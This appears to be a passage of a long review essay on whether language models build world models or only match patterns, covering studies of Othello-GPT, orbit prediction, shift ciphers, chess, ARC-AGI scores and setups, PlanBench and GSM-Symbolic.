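Othello-GPT did better, but only when trained on random games. That version scored well on compression and distinction, while one that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games scored poorly. Van Duijn and colleagues explain the difference by saying that random games cover every part of the game, while experts and taxi drivers stick to sensible moves. This is plausible, but the random set also had more than 100 times as many games. The taxi results suggest that variety matters more than quantity, because adding simulated traffic gave the model about ten times as many routes and hardly improved its scores. Variety doesn't fully explain the results either, since even random routes produced a compression score of only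 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues had the same meaning, it often gave different answers about what could follow from them. GPT-4 is now an old model, but anyone can repeat the test on a new one because it needs only the model's answers.

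### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. The same law also explains falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

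Researchers trained a neural network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which, unlike an ordinary probe, tests how a network learns. They gave the network a little extra training on a new task whose answers depended only on the true state of the system (the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities). A network that already organises orbits by that state should use it to generalise from the new examples. This network often treated similar states differently and different states alike.

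In a more concrete version of the test, researchers trained the model to predict the force on a planet, then used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

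A much smaller test covered three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received a planet's positions and ten correct force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the models' training data. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never said that they were forces, so a model could fail because it didn't identify them as forces, even if it could have calculated a force when asked for one.

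In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens don't show which bins are adjacent, so the network had to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly have found a law that depends on distance.

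They then trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors wouldn't build up. A network given 100 past positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When limited to the last two positions, it represented the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for force. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, but they make it hard to fit an ellipse.

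This weakens the conclusion that transformers can't learn such laws. It also shows that a network may have a good world model other than the one the experimenter was looking for. The network with the long view had found Kepler's model, and it predicted orbits better than the one that had found Newton's. But Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they already knew what Newton's law requires. They relied on linear probes, and didn't edit the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. They also didn't repeat the test of learning new tasks, which the original network had failed.

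### Which denials the evidence refutes

A system trained only to predict sequences can represent what the sequences are about. Li and colleagues found a clear case when they edited Othello boards, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible. The date experiment extends the result, in a small way, to a model trained on ordinary text.

A more modest denial has held up much better. On this view, models' representations of the world are patchy, tied to particular tasks and liable to break when something unusual happens. The view predicts partial world models, and both the Manhattan results and the heuristics for arithmetic fit it well. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar distinction between a weak sense of "world model", in which the state can be decoded from the network, and a strong sense, in which the representation is also coherent, used by the network and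 applicable to new situations. They think the evidence mostly supports the weak sense.

People who say that language models do have world models should be equally specific about what counts as one. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that models should develop them and that "they do", and supports this mainly with Othello-GPT and the maps in Llama 2. But if a model has a world model whenever a probe can read the state of the world from its activations, then the taxi model has one of Manhattan too, even though the map implied by its routes includes flyovers that don't exist.

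To settle the matter for a particular model, the two sides would have to agree on a pass mark before the test. Suppose an experimenter invents a town, describes its streets in text and asks a model for directions. The believer might predict:

*After two different routes to the same junction, the model will accept the same onward directions at least 90% of the time. Closing one street on each journey will lower its share of valid routes by no more than five percentage points.*

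The sceptic might predict less than 50% agreement and a loss of at least 30 points, which is roughly what happened to the taxi model with 1% detours. Any result in between would favour neither side. The junctions should differ in which turns they allow, or a model could do well by guessing, as the Connect Four program did. As with the shuffled-digit test, the two sides must also agree on whether the model may run code, since a program could store a map that the network lacks.

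If researchers can access the model's activations, they could also edit them so that a probe decodes a different junction, then check whether at least 80% of the next turns are legal from the new junction but not from the old one. As a control, they would make random changes of the same size, which should almost never have that effect.

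## Whether training statistics predict where models fail

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out which questions a language model should get wrong, given that it was trained on next-word prediction (also called autoregression). Critics who call language models pattern matchers have often been vague about which mistakes to expect. The paper doesn't claim that models only match patterns, but we should expect the errors it predicts if they do, and not if they have learned general procedures.

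### Deriving the errors

Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, has a better memory for places than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. McCoy and colleagues look at language models in the same way, by asking what problem they developed to solve. That problem is predicting the next word of internet text. From this, they made three predictions about tasks that have only one right answer:

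- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare tasks of equal difficulty.
- They will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text.
- They will sometimes do better when the input is probable, but this effect will be weaker.

The first prediction relies on the fact that neural networks usually improve with more examples. The second comes from Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output with the highest probability given the input, and

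P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, STAY becomes FGNL. A coded message has only one correct decoding, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other candidate, and how common the answer is shouldn't matter. But a network learns these probabilities only approximately.

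Suppose the message is FGNM, which decodes to STAZ. The model has learned that Z becomes M with a probability of 90%, but it also gives a 5% probability to Y becoming M. Suppose too that STAY is 1,000 times as common as STAZ. The first three letters fit both candidates equally well, so the odds in favour of STAY are

(0.05 / 0.90) × 1,000 ≈ 56 to 1

and the model gives the wrong answer. If it had put the chance of Y becoming M at one in 100,000, it would have favoured STAZ by about 100 to 1. The bias should therefore fade as a model learns the cipher better. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models actually do this calculation, only that a good predictor of text should behave as if it did.

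Input probability should matter less than output probability, because a rare answer is a problem whenever the model is at all unsure, while a rare input is a problem only if the task depends on having seen that input before.

These predictions were risky because none of the differences should appear if models had learned to decode rot-13 by counting back 13 letters. Someone who does this can decode nonsense as well as a news headline, and can also count back 12 letters to decode rot-12.

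### GPT-4 and o1

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To vary how probable the text was, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, then shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's results included these:

| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
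|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding text in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

All three predictions held for GPT-4, though GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect of input probability on the cipher. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, which is less than a hundredth as common online as rot-13, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6 rather than 490.2.

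GPT-4 reads tokens rather than letters, but it spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so its failures don't come from lacking the letters it needed.

GPT-4's scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the predictions are less dated because they are comparative. McCoy and colleagues claimed that some questions are harder for language models than others, not that models can't answer them. The claim would fail if a model made many mistakes that were unrelated to probability.

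McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from September 2024. They found that its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. This was a cleaner test because the predictions had been published a year earlier, and because o1's training rewarded correct reasoning as well as likely text, which gave good reason to think the effects would disappear.

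The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared in o1. For example, o1 was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate with the second letters. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden sentences were improbable, it was better at rot-13 than at a shift of 12. Lakatos would have called this explanation progressive, because it led to a new prediction that turned out to be true.

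There is less evidence on newer models, and nobody seems to have published results for the full set of tasks on the leading models of 2026. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o, given a cipher with a shift of 12, got natural text exactly right more often than random strings. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically written instructions improved decoding most at uncommon shifts, as one would expect if models had seen fewer examples of those shifts in training.

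### Familiar tasks made strange

A difference between a common task and a rare one could also arise because the rare one is harder in some way that the experimenters missed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took tasks that models did well and changed one rule while keeping the method the same. They asked for sums in base 9, where 10 comes straight after 8 and 27 + 62 = 100. They also invented a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game. (Apple's GSM-Symbolic test makes a milder change, mostly to the names and numbers in school maths problems.)

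A model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would still get some sums right, such as 12 + 13. Wu and colleagues therefore also checked whether models had understood the new rule, for instance by asking which number follows a given number in base 9, where 30 comes after 28.

Across eleven such tasks, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly did better than chance on the changed versions but consistently worse than on the originals. A model that could only recite should have scored close to chance on the changed versions, and one with a fully general method should have shown no drop. But people would do worse on the changed versions too, as with the shuffled digits, so a drop alone doesn't show that a system lacks the general method.

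Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested more recent models. They used 500 positions that are common in master games, 500 that arose after each side had made ten random moves, and 500 with the pieces placed at random. With reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level, the models proposed illegal moves at these rates:

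| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a system that applied them should not start breaking them on an unusual board. Some of the rise in illegal answers has other causes. Nearly half of Claude's "illegal" answers were moves in invalid notation, though this was rare for Gemini. A player in a random position may also start in check, which rules out most moves. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that future tests match positions by the number of legal moves. Still, differences in that number are unlikely to explain all of Gemini's rise from 0.2% to 51.6%.

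Their conclusions about reasoning are less convincing. They measured how much value each move lost compared with the best one, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Letting GPT-5 reason at moderate length cut its average loss by 77% in common positions and by 65% in random ones. The ratio of its loss in random positions to its loss in common ones therefore rose from 16 to 25, which they took as a sign that written reasoning mainly amplifies memory. But the difference between the two losses shrank from about 800 points to under 300. A large ratio is also poor evidence of memorisation, because the chess engine Leela, which made no illegal moves, had average losses ranging from about 4 to 54 across the three sets, a ratio of nearly 14.

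### Checking models against their training text

The crudest version of the pattern-matching thesis is Manheim's Markovian reading, which holds that a model's predictions copy how often each token followed the same string in the training text. Researchers can check this for models whose training text is public. Izzo (2026) did so for the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. He measured the gap between model and text on a scale from 0, where the two give identical probabilities, to 1, where they have no overlap. The gap was at most 0.0056 for a fifth of the strings in a sample chosen to cover a range of lengths and frequencies.

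The closest matches between the model's predictions and the corpus counts were mainly on templates and stock pieces of computer code, which have only one likely continuation. Many of the worst matches were on strings that occurred only once or twice. For example, "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" appears once in the corpus, so the counts give 100% to whatever followed it. The model had generalised, so it reasonably spread its probability over many other continuations. It also matched poorly on some very common strings with many possible continuations, and those mismatches are errors because it had seen plenty of examples.

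Izzo tested only strings from the training text, since counts don't help with strings that aren't in it. His results refute the crudest version of the thesis, but they are all consistent with the sceptical view that models blend many similar passages.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia models with corpus counts at different stages of training. On trivia questions, agreement with the counts peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models kept getting more answers right. So the later improvement didn't come from matching the counts more closely. But nearly nine-tenths of the matching strings were five tokens or shorter, so the models could have been learning longer-range statistics.

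### What small models can show

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) chose the training data, as Marcus had in 1998, and trained models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation replaced every letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and the other moved the first letter to the end. Each question asked for two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer. For example, replacing and then moving turns APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN.

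The models got every question right when they had seen its combination of operations in training. When trained on three of the four combinations and tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

Another result shows that the models had instead learned to repeat the routine from training. A model trained only on "replace, then move" always gave the right answer to "move, then replace", but its intermediate string was always wrong. The order doesn't affect the final string, so the model could replace first, as it had in training, and still be correct.

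This is strong evidence of pattern matching in those models, but their training did not favour any other approach. With only three combinations to learn, memorising three routines works as well as learning to combine operations. The same was largely true of Marcus's networks. A large language model is trained on thousands of operations in countless combinations, so memorising each one is much less practical. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after giving Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B extra training on this material. That answers an objection about model size, but the extra training was just as narrow.

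They also prove a theorem that is less informative than it looks. It says that error on new questions is at most

training error + 2*B*Δ + a sampling term

where *B* is the largest possible error and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. If the test consists entirely of a combination that was missing from training, Δ is 1. The limit is then at least 2*B*, twice the largest error that could occur, so the theorem allows anything from perfect answers to total failure.

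Small models are more useful when researchers check the results on large ones. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus sentences comparing, for example, the areas of countries. Early in training, a model asked whether France or Brazil is larger tended to choose France, the country it had seen mentioned more often. Later it favoured whichever country came first, or whichever came last, in the question. Finally, its answers followed the real areas.

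Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, so going by mentions is a reasonable strategy. When Chan and colleagues chose training passages that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early phase became much weaker, which showed that the training text causes the model to use this strategy. They also varied the share of comparison sentences in the training data. The model never learned to compare areas when the share was 0.01%, but it did at 0.1%.

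They then looked for the same phases in OLMo-2, a family of models trained on natural text alone. In the 32-billion-parameter version, frequency best predicted the answers at the earliest available stage for 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, for which the more frequently mentioned item is usually the wrong answer. The phases mostly came in the same order as in the small models.

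But only the two largest versions, with 13 and 32 billion parameters, learned to compare countries' areas correctly. Someone who had studied only the 1 and 7 billion versions might have concluded that language models can't do it. Small models seem decent for predicting which shortcuts a model will use first, but poor for predicting whether it will stop relying on them.

A compromise is to put artificial tasks into ordinary training text at known frequencies, as *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) did. According to Izzo, that study found that training examples interfere with each other much more in small models. If so, small models may fail on rare tasks partly because they have limited capacity.

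### People are biased too

Better performance on familiar questions refutes the idea that a model applies an exact procedure regardless of content. It hardly helps to decide whether the model uses only statistics, because a system that reasons but leans towards familiar answers would also do better on them.

People have similar biases. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. You have to say which cards to turn over to check the rule. The correct answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version with the same logic, about checking whether people drinking beer were old enough. About three-quarters solved it, while none solved the abstract version.

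In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from the statements before them. They varied whether the argument was valid and whether its conclusion was believable. People accepted the conclusions this often:

| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

Logic clearly affected people's answers, since the two rows differ, and so did belief, since the two columns differ. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models show similar content effects on this kind of reasoning task.

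Chess players also depend on familiarity. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that a master remembered positions from real games far better than a beginner did, but lost almost all of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

So it is unfair to treat a content effect as proof that a machine can't reason while excusing the same effect in people. But the comparison has limits. A person who has just decoded a sentence by counting back 13 letters would not write an unrelated sentence about the apocalypse when asked to count back 12. And people's ability to reason despite their biases doesn't show that models reason.

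### Which mistakes would tell the two apart

Evans, Barston and Pollard could separate the effects of logic and belief because they varied both. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy did something similar with shift ciphers in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), asking models to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. They first described the results that different decoding methods would produce.

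A model that follows exact rules should get everything right at every shift. One that has memorised common ciphers should do best at 13. One that follows the procedure but sometimes slips should do worse as the number of steps grows. Decoding a letter with a shift of *n* takes *n* steps backwards or 26 − *n* steps forwards, whichever is fewer. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of decoding a seven-letter word is 0.99 to the power of 7 × min(*n*, 26 − *n*):

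| Shift | Steps per letter | Words decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 93% |
| 12 | 12 | 43% |
| 13 | 13 | 40% |
| 25 | 1 | 93% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as this calculation predicts. But it jumped at 13, where a procedure that can go wrong at each step should do worst, so memory was clearly helping. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B followed similar patterns. In a statistical analysis of GPT-4's results, Prabhakar and colleagues found that the number of steps still predicted its accuracy after they accounted for how common the shift and the answer were. GPT-4 also sometimes shifted letters the right distance in the wrong direction, which is a natural mistake for a model following a procedure and hard to explain by how common the answer is.

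GPT-4's written steps show the two influences competing. With common words in rot-13, it got 70 out of 100 right, but in 55 of those 70 it had written at least one wrong letter in its steps. With nonsense strings and a shift of 4, it worked out every letter correctly 21 times, then gave a wrong final answer in 14 of them. It got only 8 of those 100 strings right, but even that can't be luck, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings.

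These results suggest a way to distinguish a model that uses only statistics from one that reasons with a statistical bias. Here, a model uses only statistics if its accuracy depends only on how often it has seen the task, the input and the answer.

| Test | Only statistics | Reasoning with a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Add steps while keeping the task and answer equally rare | No steady decline | Accuracy falls with each step |
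| Use random letters instead of words | Almost no right answers | Fewer right answers, but far more than chance |
| Let the model write out its steps on a rare task | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Look at the wrong answers | Fluent text that barely fits the input | Small slips, usually towards more common words |

By these criteria, GPT-4 was mostly a biased and unreliable reasoner when it could write out its steps. It then averaged 32% on the cipher, but scored zero at most shifts when it had to answer at once. Without written steps, it fit the other column much better, as the apocalypse answer shows. So "GPT-4 reasons" and "GPT-4 matches patterns" could both be fair descriptions, depending on the prompt.

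Measuring a model's bias first and then predicting its mistakes would be more convincing still. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure the bias. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 are given random strings with no hidden message and asked which shift produced them. Every shift is equally plausible, so any consistent preference must come from the model. A researcher could then check whether that model's errors on real messages lean towards the same shifts.

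All these tests work only if the model makes mistakes. For a model that rarely does, the number of tokens it uses may be a better measure. Although o1 got nearly all the acronyms right, it used far more tokens for those made from second letters than for those made from first letters. It also used more for rare shift ciphers than for common ones, but about as many for the rare and common versions of the other three kinds of task in the comparison.

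## What gains on reasoning tests showed

Several groups of researchers have built reasoning tests that a model should not be able to pass from memory. Some wrote new puzzles, and others changed the names or numbers in familiar problems. Models did badly on these tests a few years ago, but newer models do very well on several of them. How much this counts against the pattern-matching thesis depends partly on what the researchers said beforehand that a pass would mean, and most of them said far more about what a failure would mean.

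### Coloured grids

François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1. In one of its public puzzles, each "before" grid has green lines on a black background. In the "after" grid, every black area that the lines completely enclose turns yellow, while areas with a gap in their border stay black. The solver gets a new "before" grid and must produce the "after" grid with every cell correct. Another puzzle may depend on symmetry or on which shape is largest, so solving the first helps little with the second. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

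Chollet said in advance what a pass would mean. He suggested in his 2019 paper that a program with human-level scores could learn, from a few demonstrations, to do many tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. He also admitted that nobody had yet shown that the test measured this.

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He thought that older language models stored millions of small programs and retrieved the one that suited the prompt, whereas o3 could combine them into a new program for a new puzzle. He could only speculate about how o3 did this.

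He also wrote that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the test had never been an "acid test" for AGI. He expected that o3 might score below 30% on the next version, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%.

The o3 score called for caution. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. By then, a large ensemble of contest programs that used little compute could also score 81% on private puzzles, and nobody thought those programs could reason about much else.

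ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%, far below Chollet's ceiling, although this was the released version of o3, not the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, used the score as evidence that AGI was not close. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

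The foundation questions what these later scores show. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get round the tests without copying any private puzzles. A model invents similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few private puzzles would be very different from everything the model had practised on. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

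### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to find out by experiment what its moves do and what counts as winning. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work differently, which makes it harder to prepare for them by practising on close copies.

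The score for each level is the ratio of a human baseline number of moves to the model's number, squared. If the baseline is 10 moves and the model takes 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matched the human baseline on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7%. A total score of 60% therefore doesn't mean a model won 60% of the games.

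The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it had ten people try each game and kept only those that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

This time the foundation defined a pass before any system came close to passing. A system beats ARC-AGI-3 if it needs no more moves than people do, on average, across all the private games, none of which it has seen before. The table gives the scores on all three versions. The figures in brackets come from an adapted setup that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning.

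| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | – | – |
| May 2025 | o3 | – | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% (99.9%) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% (100%) |

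With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra met ARC Prize's standard on the 55 private games used for commercial models. It took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than models even after models learned to finish the games, and it reported its mistake in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The same post describes the notes that Astra wrote while it played. In one game it recorded "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where "empty" meant that it was carrying nothing. Kambhampati's lab found that a model's written steps are not always a record of what it computes. But in the standard setup, a model loses most of its earlier thinking unless it writes it in these notes, so it probably uses them to play.

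After the result, ARC Prize repeated that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It also said that the games had required systems to build causal models of an unfamiliar world, and that Astra had met this requirement. The second statement matters much more to the claim that language models only match patterns, because a system can fall well short of AGI and still do more than recombine its training text.

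### One model, two scores

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled in July 2026 when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, could hardly play ARC-AGI-3. They found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn, and once the record grew long enough, the software deleted the oldest moves too. When the researchers let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

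*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, with the same games. A sceptic who bet in October that OpenAI's next model would stay below 80% would have won on the standard setup and lost on the adapted one. The ranking of models also changes with the setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one with 81.2%.

Scores from different setups are easy to confuse. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for relying on that figure. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at 99.95% but doesn't indicate that the setups differ. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

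Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rejects software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The foundation had already seen that custom software can raise a model's score on one game without helping on another. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software from Duke University, whose designers had worked with a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the software. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 99% from Claude models by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. It is hard to say how much of that score is due to the models and how much to the people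 who gave them this method.

The adapted setup is the better test of whether a model can work out the rules of a new game. It lets the model remember its earlier thinking, as human players do, and this gives the model no information about the game. The length of that thinking seems to matter less than being able to remember it. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, against 35.2% on the standard one.

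The standard setup instead measures how models compare when they all get the same minimal software. Either setup is fine if both sides choose it beforehand. They also need to fix how much computing the model may use, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* had pointed out that more computing increases accuracy. Otherwise each side can pick the score it prefers after seeing the results.

### Blocks under false names

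Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues in Kambhampati's group published PlanBench in 2022. It includes the block-stacking problems that Kambhampati used to test his retrieval theory. In the disguised version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "stack" becomes "overcome", and a block with nothing on top of it has "province". The prompt still explains what each action requires and changes.

GPT-4 solved about a third of the plain problems and almost none of the disguised ones. In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B solved 63% of the plain problems but under 1% of the disguised ones. These differences were too large for clumsy wording to explain.

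In September 2024 the same group tested o1-preview. It solved 98% of the plain problems, 53% of the disguised ones and 37% of a version that replaced the names with random strings. It solved only 24% of longer plain problems, which needed at least 20 steps. The group described the improvement as very large and began to call such systems large reasoning models, to distinguish them from the language models it still considered retrievers.

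Kambhampati had said that success after extra training on planning problems would not show that a model could plan, but he had not said what score would show this for a model whose training he couldn't inspect. The fall from 98% to 37% is still strong evidence that names affected o1-preview's performance. But 37% is far too high for a system that could only retrieve familiar plans, since random guessing almost never produces a valid plan of several steps.

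Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp reported in late 2025 that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. The problems came from a planning competition, not from PlanBench. When they scrambled the names in the problems, every language model they tested solved fewer, though the losses were smaller than those of earlier models. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the obvious next step is to check whether scrambling the names makes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 solve any fewer problems.

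### The small kiwis

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic in October 2024. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates. In one question, a woman has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, then buys a tube of balls that brings the total to 62 toys, and the reader must work out how many balls the tube holds. The template replaces the name and the four numbers with variables, and the answer is always the total minus the other three numbers. The researchers made 50 versions of each question, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions.

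A program that had learned the method should do equally well on every version. Most models did slightly worse on average on the new versions than on the original questions, and their scores varied from test to test. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

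Much of this evidence was weak. A model that gets 80% of questions right will not get exactly 80 out of every 100. If its errors are independent, its score has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points, and across 50 tests the best and worst scores will typically be about 18 points apart. A range of 12 points therefore needs no special explanation. Desi Ivanova and colleagues made this criticism in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). They found that for most of the models, the average drop was also too small to distinguish from chance. They added that the templates often produced larger numbers than the original questions, which makes the arithmetic harder. GPT-4o's average fell by only 0.3 points.

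Another variant, GSM-NoOp, is harder to dismiss. It adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is still 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and o1-preview's by about 17, far more than chance could explain. A model trained on school problems in which every number matters would make this mistake. A tired pupil might also make it, assuming that the teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people.

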